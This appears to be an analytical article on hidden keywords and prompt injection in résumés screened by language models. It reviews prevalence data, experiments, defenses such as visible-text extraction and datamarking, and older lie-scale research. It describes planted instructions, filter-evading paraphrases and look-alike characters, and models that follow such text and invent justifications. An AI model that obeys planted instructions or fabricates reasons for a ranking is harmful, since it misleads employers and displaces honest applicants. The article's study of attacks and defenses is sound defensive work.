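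Hidden keywords made up 90.5% of the cases in the recent set and 95.7% in the longer one. Lists of skills were the most common kind, and others included work experience, certifications or requirements copied word for word from a job posting. Only about 140 résumés in the study, roughly one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions. About 60% of these combined several techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and then to recommend hiring, and another 28% were simple commands such as "Hire Me". Zhang and colleagues found none of the machine-generated strings that security researchers have developed to attack particular models. Kingery writes that at least 1% of résumés contained "hidden instructions", which overstates their share more than tenfold.

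Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants prefer keywords because keywords are more reliable. A hidden command may get lost when a screener sorts the résumé into fields, while a hidden skill survives. Keywords may well be more reliable, but applicants probably didn't choose them for that reason, since they seldom learn why an application succeeded or failed. They may be following advice that is older than language models.

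The study does not show which method works better because it did not test whether either works. The résumés came with no record of which applicants advanced, and the researchers chose not to experiment on live hiring systems because doing so could have harmed real applicants. Neil Gong, another of the researchers, told Kingery that such attacks would have been "completely effective" a few years ago. The hireEZ data contain no evidence for or against that claim, and the experiments that test it use made-up applications.

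The rate changed over time, but less than some accounts suggest. In the longer set it stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, including ChatGPT's first year. It rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024 and had fallen to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. If the résumés were spread evenly over the years, each half-year had about 60 flagged files before the rise and about 105 during it, a difference too large to attribute to chance. In the recent set the rate also fell, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to around 1.0% in late 2025.

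Kingery nevertheless reports that the estimated number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The number could rise while the rate fell by a third because hireEZ was processing many more résumés, about ten times as many if both figures are right. People who review flagged files will notice the growth, but it is not a sign that applicants became more inclined to hide text. The paper's abstract says that prevalence has increased noticeably over the past one to two years, which is hard to reconcile with a rate that ended 2025 where it had been before 2024.

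Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise in 2024 to growing public awareness of prompt injection, and the decline to applicants' fear of getting caught. Publicity is a plausible cause of the rise, but most of the résumés contained keywords, so publicity about the white-font trick seems likelier than publicity about attacks on chatbots. The decline could mean that fewer applicants hid text or that more hid it in ways the detector couldn't see, and the hireEZ figures aren't enough to separate these explanations.

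### An old trick

People were hiding keywords in résumés long before employers used language models. *A Resume DON'T*, a warning against the practice from Joanne Meehl Career Services, dates it to the mid-1990s, when people began to search for jobs online. That date is one career coach's recollection, but there is firmer evidence for later years. In April 2010 a reader asked the career blog Recareered (2010) whether it would help to paste the whole job description in white at the bottom of a résumé, so that the software would find a near-perfect match. The blog listed white type and microscopic type among the three most common ways to hide text, and the hireEZ rules still check for both. In *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font* (2023), the security writer Bruce Schneier described the trick's target as simple pattern matching.

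Countermeasures to hidden text are nearly as old as the trick. *Why Sneaky Resume Tactics May No Longer Aid Job Hunters*, an undated Firsthand article from the days of keyword search, describes two. VCG, a staffing-software company, made software that highlighted every keyword in a résumé and showed how often it occurred, so that a recruiter would notice words that weren't visible on the page. Trovix, another vendor, gave little credit for a skill unless the résumé tied it to a job, and moved résumés with keywords out of context to the bottom of the results. Trovix's method didn't need to detect hidden text, because a bare list of skills gained the applicant little whether it was visible or not.

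For more than four years, the share of résumés with hidden text hardly moved, even as employers took up new software and ChatGPT appeared. This history looks slower and less even than the AI-driven arms race that news stories usually describe. Applicants probably persist because hiding a list takes a minute, and those rejected for it seldom find out why. Language models also gave applicants a reason to hide instructions, which made up 4.3% of cases in the longer set and 9.5% in the recent one. The increase may be the beginning of a trend, but the two sets also come from different sources.

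This history is a reason to prefer detectors that check whether a person can see the text over ones that look for particular words. A rule that flags white type would have caught the reader's hidden job description in 2010 and catches hidden commands to chatbots now. A list of suspicious phrases needs updating every time applicants think of a new one.

### Why surveys find forty times as much

News reports often give a far higher figure than 1%. Fortune (2025), for example, reported that 41% of American job seekers admit to using hidden text to get past AI filters. The number comes from *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), Greenhouse's announcement of a survey that covered 1,200 US job seekers. Of those who had not used hidden text, 52% said they were considering it. Together, these figures would mean about 72% of American job seekers have either used hidden text or are considering it.

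According to The Star, Greenhouse, whose platform handles some 300 million applications a year, estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick of this kind. That is close to hireEZ's count but far below the 41% that Greenhouse reported for job seekers the same year.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Résumés flagged for hidden text, 2019–2025 | About 1% |
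| Greenhouse's estimate, in The Star | Résumés with a trick, first half of 2025 | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup's estimate, in The Star | Résumés with hidden text, among those it scans with AI | About 10% |
| Greenhouse survey | US hiring managers who say they have caught hidden prompts | 22% |
| Greenhouse survey | US job seekers who say they have used hidden text | 41% |

Part of the gap arises because the survey counts people and the detectors count files. Someone who hid text once and then sent out 50 ordinary applications is one user in the survey but accounts for only one file in 51. For this to explain the whole gap, people who hide text would have to do it in only about one application in 40. That is hard to believe, because hidden text stays in the file and goes out with every copy until the applicant removes it.

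Missed cases are also too few to close the gap. Even in the worst case consistent with the hireEZ sample, the rate would be about 4%, which would mean that users hide text in one application out of ten.

The most likely explanation is therefore the survey itself. Greenhouse's announcement describes the practice as "prompt injections, hidden text designed to bypass AI filters", but it does not give the exact question, the period it covered, or how Greenhouse found its respondents. Someone who had copied phrases from a job advertisement into the visible text of a résumé, or asked ChatGPT to get a résumé past the filters, might well have answered yes. Another result from the same survey suggests that people read the questions broadly. More than a third of the job seekers said they had used AI to alter their appearance, voice or background in video interviews, which could include blurring the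 background. The 41% figure is therefore better evidence that many applicants want to get past the software than that they hide text from recruiters.

The share of hiring managers who say they have caught hidden prompts, 22%, is easier to reconcile with the file counts. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a manager who has received only 25 résumés has a 22% chance of having received at least one with hidden text. Most managers have received many more than 25, so most have probably received hidden text without noticing it.

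ManpowerGroup's 10% is the outlier among the file counts. The company says it finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year. It may count accidental hidden text, which the hireEZ detectors are designed to exclude, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the hireEZ rules marked only about 2% of files before any model was used to assess intent. A staffing firm may also attract different applicants, or its software may have looser rules. The figure can't be compared with hireEZ's without a description of the method or a manual check.

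An employer can measure its own rate of hidden text by running the rule-based detector on its applications. At the hireEZ prices, checking 10,000 applications costs about a dollar. The detector would probably flag 100 to 130 of them, few enough for one person to read in a day.

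## Testing whether planted text changes an AI ranking

A recent college graduate told The New York Times that she got six interviews from 30 applications after hiding a line for the AI in her résumé. Rumage recounts that about 60 earlier applications had brought her one. If the line had no effect, chance would produce a split that lopsided only about once in 200 tries, so luck is a poor explanation. But she may also have applied for different jobs or improved the rest of her résumé, and reporters have little reason to interview people whose hidden text did nothing. An employer can settle the question for its own screener by submitting the same application with and without the text, which she couldn't do.

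### How to run the test

The auditor has the screener rank a pool of résumés for one job, adds planted text to one résumé, and has the screener rank the pool again. Planted text is any text added to sway the screener rather than inform it. It can praise the applicant, give the model an instruction, list keywords, invent experience or misstate the job's requirements. Screeners react differently to these, so each kind needs its own test.

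The order of résumés in a prompt affects a model's choice in longer lists as well as in pairs. *Can AI Judge You?* tested four models on lists of four résumés in all 24 possible orders. The strongest résumé was most likely to be selected when it came last, and less likely the nearer it was to the top. Ten résumés have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the auditor has to test many random orders instead. In each round, the auditor should use the same order with and without the planted text.

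Repeated rounds also show how much of a change is due to chance. Suppose all ten candidates are equal and the screener ranks them at random. An applicant who adds a useless line will still move up in 45% of rounds, move down in 45% and stay in the same place in 10%. The average change is zero in the long run, but over 100 rounds it could easily be as large as 0.8 places in either direction. So this test, too, needs a second ranking of the unchanged pool for comparison.

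Finally, she should vary how many résumés contain planted text. A trick that works for one applicant may not work for five at once.

### One sentence among ten résumés

In a similar test, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026, *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*) had two models rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job that asked for at least five years of experience. The models were GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model from late 2025. In some pools, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In mixed pools, five stronger candidates had ten years and five weaker ones had five. The résumés otherwise shared a template.

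The researchers added one sentence near the top or bottom of a single résumé. The sentence either praised the candidate without giving any new fact or instructed the model to favor the candidate. They ran 100 rounds of each setup in shuffled order and recorded how many places the résumé gained and how often it moved up. They put the sentence directly into the model's input, so the experiment doesn't test whether planted text would get through a parser first.

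The gains are hard to interpret without knowing the largest gain possible. Ten equal candidates have an average place of 5.5, so the most a candidate can gain on average is 4.5 places. In a mixed pool where the stronger candidates normally take the first five places, a stronger candidate starts in third on average and can gain 2 places, while a weaker one starts in eighth and can gain 7.

| Candidate with the planted sentence | Kind of sentence | Largest possible gain | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o mini |
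|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | Praise | 4.5 | 4.16 | 0.64 |
| One of ten equals | Instruction | 4.5 | 4.09 | 2.36 |
| Stronger, mixed pool | Praise | 2 | 1.46 | 0.11 |
| Stronger, mixed pool | Instruction | 2 | 1.96 | 1.03 |
| Weaker, mixed pool | Praise | 7 | 3.04 | −0.04 |
| Weaker, mixed pool | Instruction | 7 | 6.50 | 2.64 |

Among equally strong résumés, adding either sentence raised a résumé's rank in DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly as often as was possible. The résumé with the added praise moved up in 86% of rounds, out of a possible 90%, because a résumé already ranked first cannot move up. An uninformative sentence was enough to put a candidate at or near the top.

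When GPT-4o mini ranked the résumés, the one with planted praise rose in only 7% of rounds. Its average gain across all rounds was 0.64 places, so it must have risen by an average of at least 8.6 places in those rounds, or nearly from last to first. An auditor who looked only at the overall average would miss those jumps. With planted instructions, the résumé rose in 60% of rounds.

### How often weaker candidates overtake stronger ones

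Baxi and colleagues conclude that planted text is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality, and that weaker candidates "occasionally" outrank stronger ones. Their results for planted instructions on DeepSeek-V3.2 contradict both conclusions.

The weaker candidates gained 6.50 places on average and moved up in 93% of rounds. Five candidates in a pool of ten can't average worse than eighth place, so with the instruction the weaker candidates averaged 1.5 or better. A candidate who finishes below all five stronger ones is sixth at best, which can have happened in at most about a tenth of rounds given that average. In roughly nine rounds out of ten or more, then, the weaker candidate beat at least one stronger candidate. The simplest explanation that fits these figures is that the weaker candidate moved to first place about 93% of the time and didn't move otherwise.

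The mixed pool also did not weaken the effect here. The average gain across stronger and weaker candidates was 4.23 places, slightly more than the 4.09 among equal candidates. The mixed pool did weaken the effect for the other three combinations of model and sentence. "Occasionally" fits how often praise lifted weaker candidates with GPT-4o mini (7% of rounds), but it seems too weak for praise with DeepSeek-V3.2 (41%) or instructions with GPT-4o mini (46%).

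The harm to an employer in this experiment is modest, because even the weaker candidates met the job's minimum requirement. Mu, Liu and colleagues tested less suitable applicants in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025). Three people with experience in technical hiring read 61 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job postings, and unanimously judged 19 of the candidates unsuitable. The models rated about 5% of these 19 as a potential or strong match without planted text, and 42% with it, averaged over all the models and kinds of text. Nineteen pairs is a small sample, but the difference is large.

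A model that follows planted instructions may also give the recruiter a plausible reason for its recommendation. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026) tested three invented candidates for a data science job in Mannheim, the least qualified of whom had worked only as a supermarket cashier. Two versions of Qwen 3 30B, an open model from 2025, preferred a candidate with a doctorate when the résumés were clean, but both recommended the cashier when his résumé contained hidden instructions. The standard version's explanation included technical skills he hadn't listed, which a recruiter could catch by opening the résumé. The reasoning version, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, gave a reason that is harder to refute, that a native German speaker would fit in best. The paper shows that this can happen but does not measure how often.

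Checking the model's reasons against the résumé may catch many manipulated decisions. *Can AI Judge You?* compared decisions and explanations before and after attempted manipulation. Some of the attempts came from résumés and some from unauthorized staff. In all 93 cases where the decision flipped the way the manipulator wanted, the explanation had a new flaw, such as a requirement marked as met without evidence. When the decision did not change, 8 of 2,098 explanations had a new flaw.

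### What happens when many applicants do it

Baxi and colleagues also planted the same sentence in two résumés at once, then three, and so on up to all ten. They tried every possible combination (252 for five résumés) over 30 rounds. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the gains among equal candidates shrank steadily and approached zero once about eight of the ten résumés contained the sentence. On GPT-4o mini, the gains from planted instructions declined in the same way.

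Much of the decline occurs because a ranking has a fixed number of places, so one applicant can rise only if others fall. Suppose the model puts every résumé with planted text above every résumé without it, and *k* of the ten equal candidates plant some. Those candidates share the top *k* places and gain an average of (10 − *k*)/2 places, which is 4.5 when one candidate plants text, 2.5 when five do, one when eight do and none when all ten do. Each candidate without planted text loses *k*/2 places on average.

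This doesn't explain the whole decline. When eight of ten applicants plant the text, the same arithmetic predicts that more than half of them would still move up, yet the success rate was near zero. The planted sentence itself seems to have become less effective. A model can't rank each of eight candidates above everyone else, and it may rely on the rest of each résumé when most contain the same instruction. Baxi and colleagues say that the text no longer distinguishes anyone.

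Hidden instructions are far less common than that. In the hireEZ data, about one résumé in 1,400 contained them, so an applicant in a pool of 200 who hides an instruction has roughly an 87% chance of being the only one to do so. The trick is therefore most valuable now, and employers can't count on other cheaters to cancel out the advantage. If it spread, honest applicants would lose places before the cheaters' gains disappeared.

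The experiment also doesn't suggest that every applicant would end up planting text. If eight applicants plant it and gain nothing, the two honest ones are no worse off, so there is little reason to join in once most people have. If applicants could see the results, they might settle on a mix in which only some plant text, but they rarely can, and they mostly hear stories like the graduate's.

All of this applies to screeners that rank résumés side by side. A screener that scores each résumé separately might give the top score to every applicant who plants text. The employer would then need another way to choose among the tied candidates.

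### Keywords, invented jobs and false requirements

Mu and colleagues compared four kinds of planted text on 150 pairs of profiles and job postings. Each model rated a candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and the planted text counted as successful if the rating went up. The table gives success rates for five of the twelve model configurations they tested.

| Model and year | Instruction | Invented experience | Keywords | False notice that requirements are lower |
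|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 13% | 40% | 7% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 39% | 29% | 14% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 8% | 19% | 8% | 51% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning (2025) | 21% | 17% | 9% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning (2025) | 92% | 97% | 94% | 96% |

False notices about the job's requirements worked best on most models, but they were much longer than the one-line instruction and also told the model to give top ratings. Those differences may explain why they worked better.

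Keywords did worst on nearly every model, and even their low success rates may overstate their effect, because a rating that rises by chance between runs counts as a success. A rate of 7% or 8% could be mostly noise. Mu and colleagues tested only the model, so their results don't refute the view of Zhang and colleagues that keywords are the more reliable trick on screeners with a parser. Their keywords also appear to have kept the web-page code that hid them, along with labels announcing hidden skills, which might have led a model to discount them. None of these experiments tests hidden keywords on a complete screener with a parser, where they should work best.

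Most planted text failed against GPT-5 mini, but nearly all of it worked when the researchers turned the model's reasoning down to the minimum. Employers may choose that setting because it is faster. The 94% success rate for keywords is so unusual that something else may have contributed. For example, if the model rated nearly everyone low when nothing was added, almost any addition could have helped.

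### Whether newer models resist

Wharton researchers found that planted instructions had little effect on grading by several leading models from late 2025, though they tested papers, not résumés. In *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), models graded 72 student papers and 72 research papers on a ten-point scale, with and without a planted instruction to award full marks. Over roughly 40,000 gradings, the instructions raised scores from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of ten. They raised GPT-4o mini's scores by nearly 20 percentage points.

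An average change of a quarter of a point hardly matters for a term paper, but it could decide the outcome for an applicant near a cutoff. Some changes were much larger than the average. Gemini 3 Pro's scores rose by more than 10 percentage points when a long, forceful instruction appeared at the beginning or in the middle of a long paper. The leading models usually resisted the planted text, but they mentioned it in only 1.4% of trials, so an employer can't expect a warning.

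GPT-4o mini was the more resistant of the two models in Baxi and colleagues' résumé experiment, but by far the least resistant here. Employers that use a leading model probably face less risk than either of those résumé results implies. But a model's age doesn't reliably predict its resistance. DeepSeek-V3.2 dates from about the same time as the three models that resisted, and it followed almost all of the planted instructions.

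*Can AI Judge You?*, from November 2026, covers the newest models in any of these tests. Three of them, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, were released in 2026, and the fourth, GPT-OSS-120B, in 2025. When the résumé went into the prompt without protection, three of the four often followed the instructions in it. All four are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a vendor may well choose one to save money. An employer therefore needs to know which model its screener uses, and should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or its settings.

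### Four ways to protect a screener

An employer that can't retrain its model can still control what goes into the prompt. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) combines four defenses in an open-source tool.

The tool first keeps only the text that a person would see on the page, so white type, microscopic type and hidden comments never reach the model. It then deletes invisible characters inside words and replaces Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones with the Latin letters. An applicant can use either trick to make a filter miss a word it searches for, although a model may still understand the word.

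A filter then replaces phrases that address the evaluator, such as demands for a score, with a visible note so that a reviewer can see where text was removed. Finally, the tool puts the remaining text between a start marker and an end marker. The employer instructs the model to treat everything between the markers as material to judge and never as a command. The tool also deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé, since an applicant could otherwise end the block early and write outside it.

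Barach tested these defenses on 104 synthetic documents, 72 of which contained a planted instruction. Half of the instructions used well-known phrasings, and half used paraphrases meant to get past the filter. An instruction succeeded if it changed the screening outcome.

| Defenses in use | Instructions that succeeded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 of 72 | 100% |
| Instruction filter only | 44 of 72 | 61.1% |
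| Visible text only | 24 of 72 | 33.3% |
| Visible text, character cleanup and instruction filter | 12 of 72 | 16.7% |
| Marked block only | 0 of 72 | 0% |
| All four | 0 of 72 | 0% |

### How much of the ResumeShield result was built in

The screener in this test was a short program, not a language model. It divides the prompt into the employer's instructions, the marked block and everything else. It looks for commands only in the last part, and if it finds one it gives the applicant a score of 100. Text inside the marked block can affect the score only through the applicant's merits, so putting the résumé there guaranteed the 0% result.

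Barach concedes that a real model would respect the markers only partly, but argues that separation should still beat filtering. That result, however, comes from the assumption that the simulated screener always respects the markers, which guarantees that separation beats a defense that can fail.

The filtering results depend less on that assumption, and they are more encouraging than they look from the 16.7% figure alone. The test planted text in nine ways, with eight documents for each. Six of these put the text where a browser doesn't display it, so keeping only visible text would remove those 48 documents and leave exactly the 24 in the table. The other three leave a readable sentence on the page, either in plain type or disguised with odd characters. Half of those 24 documents used familiar phrasings that the filter would catch, which leaves 12. If this reconstruction is right, keeping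 only visible text stopped every hidden instruction, and a recruiter could have read on the page every instruction that got through.

That conclusion depends on the software correctly detecting which text is visible, not on how a model behaves. ResumeShield reads web-page markup and doesn't yet handle PDF or Word files, the usual formats for résumés. In those files, an applicant can also hide text behind an image or outside the page.

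*Can AI Judge You?* tested separation on real models. The researchers planted three kinds of instruction: a direct order, a false claim that management had approved an exception, and a suggestion to apply looser standards. They then warned the models that the résumé was untrusted, either with the warning alone or together with a form of marking. One form, called datamarking, replaces every space in the résumé with a symbol, so that even a single planted sentence looks different from the employer's instructions.

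Datamarking sharply reduced compliance in MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-OSS-120B followed none of the planted instructions once it was warned, with or without datamarking. Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following them even with datamarking. The paper's introduction reports that compliance fell from about 96% to below 6%, but that can't be true of Nemotron with datamarking. Datamarking takes little effort and is worth doing, but an employer should test it on its own model before relying on it.

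Mu and colleagues tested two other defenses and measured their effect on honest candidates. They added a rule to the prompt telling the model to reject anyone trying to cheat, and separately trained a model to detect instructions that didn't belong in a document. The rule lowered the success rate of planted text by 10.1 percentage points, the training by 15.4, and the two together by 26.3. But the share of honest candidates whom the model accepted fell from 46.2% to 33.7% with the rule, to 35.9% with the training, and to 26.8% with both, a drop of about two-fifths.

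### Which defenses stop hidden keywords

Most of these defenses target instructions, but most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found was keywords. Marking the résumé as data doesn't help against keywords, because a list of skills is data that the model is supposed to take into account.

| Defense | Hidden instructions | Hidden keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only visible text | Removes them | Removes them |
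| Clean up odd characters | Exposes disguised wording to the filter | No effect on ordinary words |
| Filter instructions | Catches familiar wording, misses paraphrases | No effect |
| Mark applicant text as data | Works on some models | No effect |
| Train the model to notice foreign instructions | Helps | Helps little |

The training that Mu and colleagues tried fits this pattern. It lowered the success rate from 81% to 55% for false notices about the job, but only from 16% to 12% for hidden keywords.

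Keeping only visible text is therefore the only defense on the list that deals with the usual case. It also means the employer doesn't have to judge intent, but false claims in visible text still reach the model.

An employer can also check this step without running hundreds of rankings. It can add hidden text to a few résumés, run them through the extraction software, and compare the output with that from the clean versions. If the outputs match character for character, the hidden text cannot influence the model.

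## Detecting exaggerated answers and correcting scores

Removing hidden text does not remove false claims in visible text. Barach leaves such claims out of ResumeShield's scope because they concern truthfulness rather than planted text. Psychologists worked on the problem of truthfulness for decades, most often using lie scales.

### How a lie scale works

Almost everyone has certain small faults, so a person who denies them all is probably trying to impress. Röhner, Thoss and Uziel (2023), in *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring*, describe the usual test items, which either claim admirable behavior that few people manage ("When I hear people talking privately, I avoid listening") or deny a common fault ("I never swear"). The test's designers mix these items with ordinary questions and count the implausibly virtuous answers. One such answer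 means little, since some people really never swear, but a dozen look suspicious.

*Impression Management across Applicant and Incumbent Contexts* (Filipkowski, 2012), a dissertation that reviews this research, dates the earliest lie scale to 1942. *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology* (Crowne and Marlowe, 1960) traces statistical corrections for faking back to 1946. It also introduced a scale of 33 true-or-false items that most researchers came to use. Lie scales were still common decades later. In a 2003 survey that Filipkowski cites, 56% of the 36 psychologists who replied used a personality test with a built-in lie scale when selecting staff.

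Some employers rejected applicants with high lie scores, whatever their other scores. Others kept these applicants but lowered their personality scores. They usually multiplied the lie score by a number that reflected how closely the two scores moved together, then subtracted the result from the personality score. Both methods work only if the lie score measures lying.

### What a correction takes away

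Ones and colleagues found that lie scores overlap with real traits, most of all with emotional stability, where the correlation was 0.37, according to Filipkowski. For conscientiousness it was 0.20. Suppose an employer uses the 0.37 figure to correct emotional stability scores, so that each standard deviation on the lie scale lowers an applicant's score by 0.37 standard deviations. An honest applicant at the edge of the top tenth has a lie score two standard deviations above average because she really is that well behaved. The correction lowers her score by 0.74 standard deviations, which drops her out of the top quarter.

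Corrections also do little to improve prediction. If *v* is the test's validity, *t* is the correlation between the lie scale and the trait, and *p* is the correlation between the lie scale and job performance, the corrected score has a validity of (*v* − *p* × *t*) / √(1 − *t*²). *Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection* reports a *p* of 0.01. With that value and a *t* of about 0.20, correcting a conscientiousness test raises its validity only from 0.20 to 0.202. A correction can help much only if the lie scale is strongly related to the trait, to performance or to both, and it seldom is.

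Some people doubt that lie scales measure real virtue. In a 2010 study that Filipkowski describes, students and their roommates both rated the students' personalities. Lie scores correlated substantially with the self-ratings but hardly at all with the roommates' ratings. If high scorers were more agreeable and conscientious, their roommates should have noticed. The students had no reason to fake, however, so the scales may have measured a general habit of describing oneself generously. If so, an employer who subtracted lie scores from applicants' personality scores would be penalizing that habit rather than lying.

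### Separating self-deception from deliberate faking

In 1984 the psychologist Delroy Paulhus proposed splitting lie scales into two parts. One measures self-deception, the sincere but inflated self-image that Rosse and colleagues distinguish from faking, with items such as "I always know why I like things." The other measures impression management, or deliberately shaping answers to look good, with items such as "I never cover up my mistakes." *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* (2025) still uses this division and treats only impression management as faking.

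If a test could measure impression management and self-deception separately, an employer could correct for the first and leave the second alone. Michels (2004), in *Self-Deception, Impression Management, and Motivating Contexts*, found some experimental support for this separation. The impression management items picked up distortion, while the self-deception items behaved more like a personality trait. In other research, however, students who were told to fake scored well over a standard deviation higher on both parts, so deliberate faking also raises the self-deception score, which is meant to reflect sincere belief.

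The impression management scale also appears to measure real traits. Rosse and colleagues used it at the ski resort, and among the existing employees there, who had little reason to fake, it correlated at −0.54 with impulsiveness. Perhaps the employees who scored high were shading their answers out of habit, but some of them were probably just careful people.

Röhner and colleagues tested whether people with high impression management scores fake differently from everyone else. They reanalyzed data from 260 people who had faked an extraversion test, and trained two kinds of machine-learning model to predict each person's impression management score from the faked answers. One kind failed throughout, and the other succeeded only when people were trying to look more extraverted, though that is what most applicants would do. These results are weak support for a scale that employers have used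 to reject people.

### Do corrected scores match honest ones?

Ellingson, Sackett and Hough (1999), in *Social desirability corrections in personality measurement*, tested the correction on individuals. The same people took a personality test under instructions to answer honestly and under instructions to fake, and the researchers compared each person's corrected score with their honest one. The scores were not close, and the researchers concluded that the correction was ineffective.

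The likely reason is that people with the same lie score can inflate their other answers by very different amounts. For example, two applicants might both score 60 on conscientiousness after faking and have identical lie scores, so the employer subtracts six points from each. If honest answers would have given one of them 50 and the other 58, the corrected score of 54 is four points too high for the first and four points too low for the second. The average is still right, which may be why corrected averages in this literature often resemble honest averages. But an employer hires individuals, and the corrected scores don't show which of the two is more conscientious.

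*Exploring how response distortion of personality measures affects individuals* (Stewart, Darnold and colleagues, 2010) studied hiring errors by comparing people's scores from a simulated job application with their scores when they had no reason to distort. Common corrections did not reliably identify the people who had distorted, and subtracting lie scores eliminated some who had not. Filipkowski reports the worst figures. In some scenarios the corrections kept 75% of the fakers, and in some they removed 35% of the honest applicants. If both happened in the same scenario, removing people at random would have been better, because the corrections removed a larger share of the honest applicants than of the fakers.

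Stewart and colleagues also found that many people who distorted their answers didn't raise their scores enough to reach the top of the list. This makes distortion somewhat less harmful to an employer who hires only a few people, but it doesn't help the employer identify the distorters who did reach the top.

### Does rejecting suspected fakers improve the workforce?

An employer might accept some unfairness to individuals if the people it hired performed better. Schmitt and Oswald studied this in a 2006 simulation, which Filipkowski cites as evidence that corrections do not raise average performance. They ranked simulated applicants by test score, rejected those with the highest scores on a faking measure, and replaced them with the next people on the list. They then compared the average performance of the hires before and after the replacements. They varied the share of applicants rejected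 for high faking scores (0%, 5%, 15% or 30%), the share hired (10%, 20% or 50%), the size of the applicant pool, the validity of the test, and the correlations of the faking measure with test scores and performance. They ran each of the 2,304 combinations 1,000 times.

Rejecting suspected fakers made very little difference to average performance. The test's validity accounted for 59% of the variation in the results and the selection ratio for another 23%. An employer would therefore gain much more from a better test or more applicants per job than from a lie scale.

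A rough calculation with values from their range shows how small the effect is. With a test validity of 0.20 and a large pool, the top tenth of applicants by test score will perform on average 0.35 standard deviations above the typical applicant. Suppose the employer first rejects the 15% with the highest lie scores, and lie scores correlate at 0.20 with test scores. If lie scores are unrelated to performance, the average falls to 0.34 because the employer is choosing from a smaller pool. If people with high lie scores tend to perform slightly worse (a correlation of −0.10), it rises to 0.38. If they tend to perform slightly better (0.10), it falls to 0.30.

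Schmitt and Oswald's simulation probably overstates the benefit of the practice, because they assumed a faking measure that made no mistakes. But it may understate what a good detector could do. The lowest selection ratio they simulated was 10%, while the damage at the ski resort was greatest in the top 5%. An employer that hires so few people would gain more from finding the extreme fakers, but lie scales are not accurate enough to identify them.

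Filipkowski expected impression management to be a useful skill for salespeople, so that rejecting people for it would cost a company revenue. But in her data it had almost no relationship with weekly sales (a correlation of −0.07), and rejecting high scorers or correcting their scores improved the average performance of those who remained. Schmitt and Oswald also found a small gain when the correlation was slightly negative. Filipkowski's correlation was too weak to distinguish from zero, though, so the improvement could easily be luck.

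### Bogus items, response times and answer patterns

Lie scales ask about virtues that some people really have, so researchers looked for claims that nobody could truthfully make. In the overclaiming technique, people rate how well they know each item on a list of people, things or events, some of which do not exist. A bookkeeping version might list five accounting standards, one of them invented. In studies from 2003 that Filipkowski reviews, a fifth of the items were bogus, and the technique still worked when researchers warned people about the bogus items and asked them to fake their answers. In a later study, real applicants for sales and management jobs overclaimed most on bogus items specific to the job.

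Claiming to know an invented standard is better evidence of exaggeration than claiming never to swear, because the first claim must be false. It may still be an honest mistake, since invented names have to sound real. Hogrefe, which sells personality tests and so has an interest in the subject, raises another objection in *Faking Personality Assessment*. People with higher cognitive ability tend to have higher overclaiming scores, so an employer who rejected overclaimers might lose some of its brightest applicants.

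Studies disagree on whether fakers answer more slowly or faster than honest people. In an experiment with 116 students, those who were faking answered faster if they had read a description of the job, which may be one reason for the disagreement. Real applicants have nearly always read one. People may also answer slowly because of a second language, a disability or a poor internet connection.

Unusual answer patterns are more promising. In a 2007 study, 215 students described themselves with lists of adjectives, once honestly and once as if they badly wanted a job. The researchers added a point for each answer that was more common among the fakers and subtracted one for each answer that was more common among the honest. In people whose data had not been used to develop the scoring, the totals correlated at 0.45 and 0.67 with whether someone was faking.

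Those are high correlations for psychology, but they still leave many errors. If the totals follow a bell curve and half the people are faking, the best single cutoff misclassifies about 31% of people at a correlation of 0.45 and about 18% at 0.67. An employer who wants to flag no more than 5% of honest people would catch only about 26% of the fakers at 0.45 and 56% at 0.67. Hogrefe cites a survey in which 32% of respondents admitted to exaggerating their good traits on questionnaires. Among 1,000 applicants with that rate of faking, the employer would flag 84 to 180 of the 320 fakers and 34 honest people. Students told to fake also do so more blatantly than real applicants, so results with real applicants would probably be worse.

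In a simpler version of the method, some researchers count how often a person picks the most extreme answer. George (2020), in *Fake It to Make It*, points out that honest people may also give many extreme answers, and that there is no evidence the count improves predictions of performance.

Machine-learning models can compare every answer at once, but practice changes which answers reveal faking. *Lying on the Dissection Table* (2022) reports experiments in which people faked a conscientiousness test. When they faked high scores without practice, the most revealing item was about wasting time before settling down to work. After three practice rounds, it was one about never being able to get organized. An employer that trained a detector on beginners might miss applicants who had taken several such tests, as job seekers do.

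Röhner and colleagues note that psychologists have been trying to detect faking reliably for more than 100 years, and that every method still misclassifies some people.

### Can ChatGPT fake a test without getting caught?

Faking well used to require some insight into what the employer wanted. Now an applicant can paste the job description and the questions into a chatbot. Phillips and Robie, in *Can a computer outfake a human?*, tried this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper. Most matched or beat people on a personality test that is easy to fake, but had more trouble with one designed to be harder to fake.

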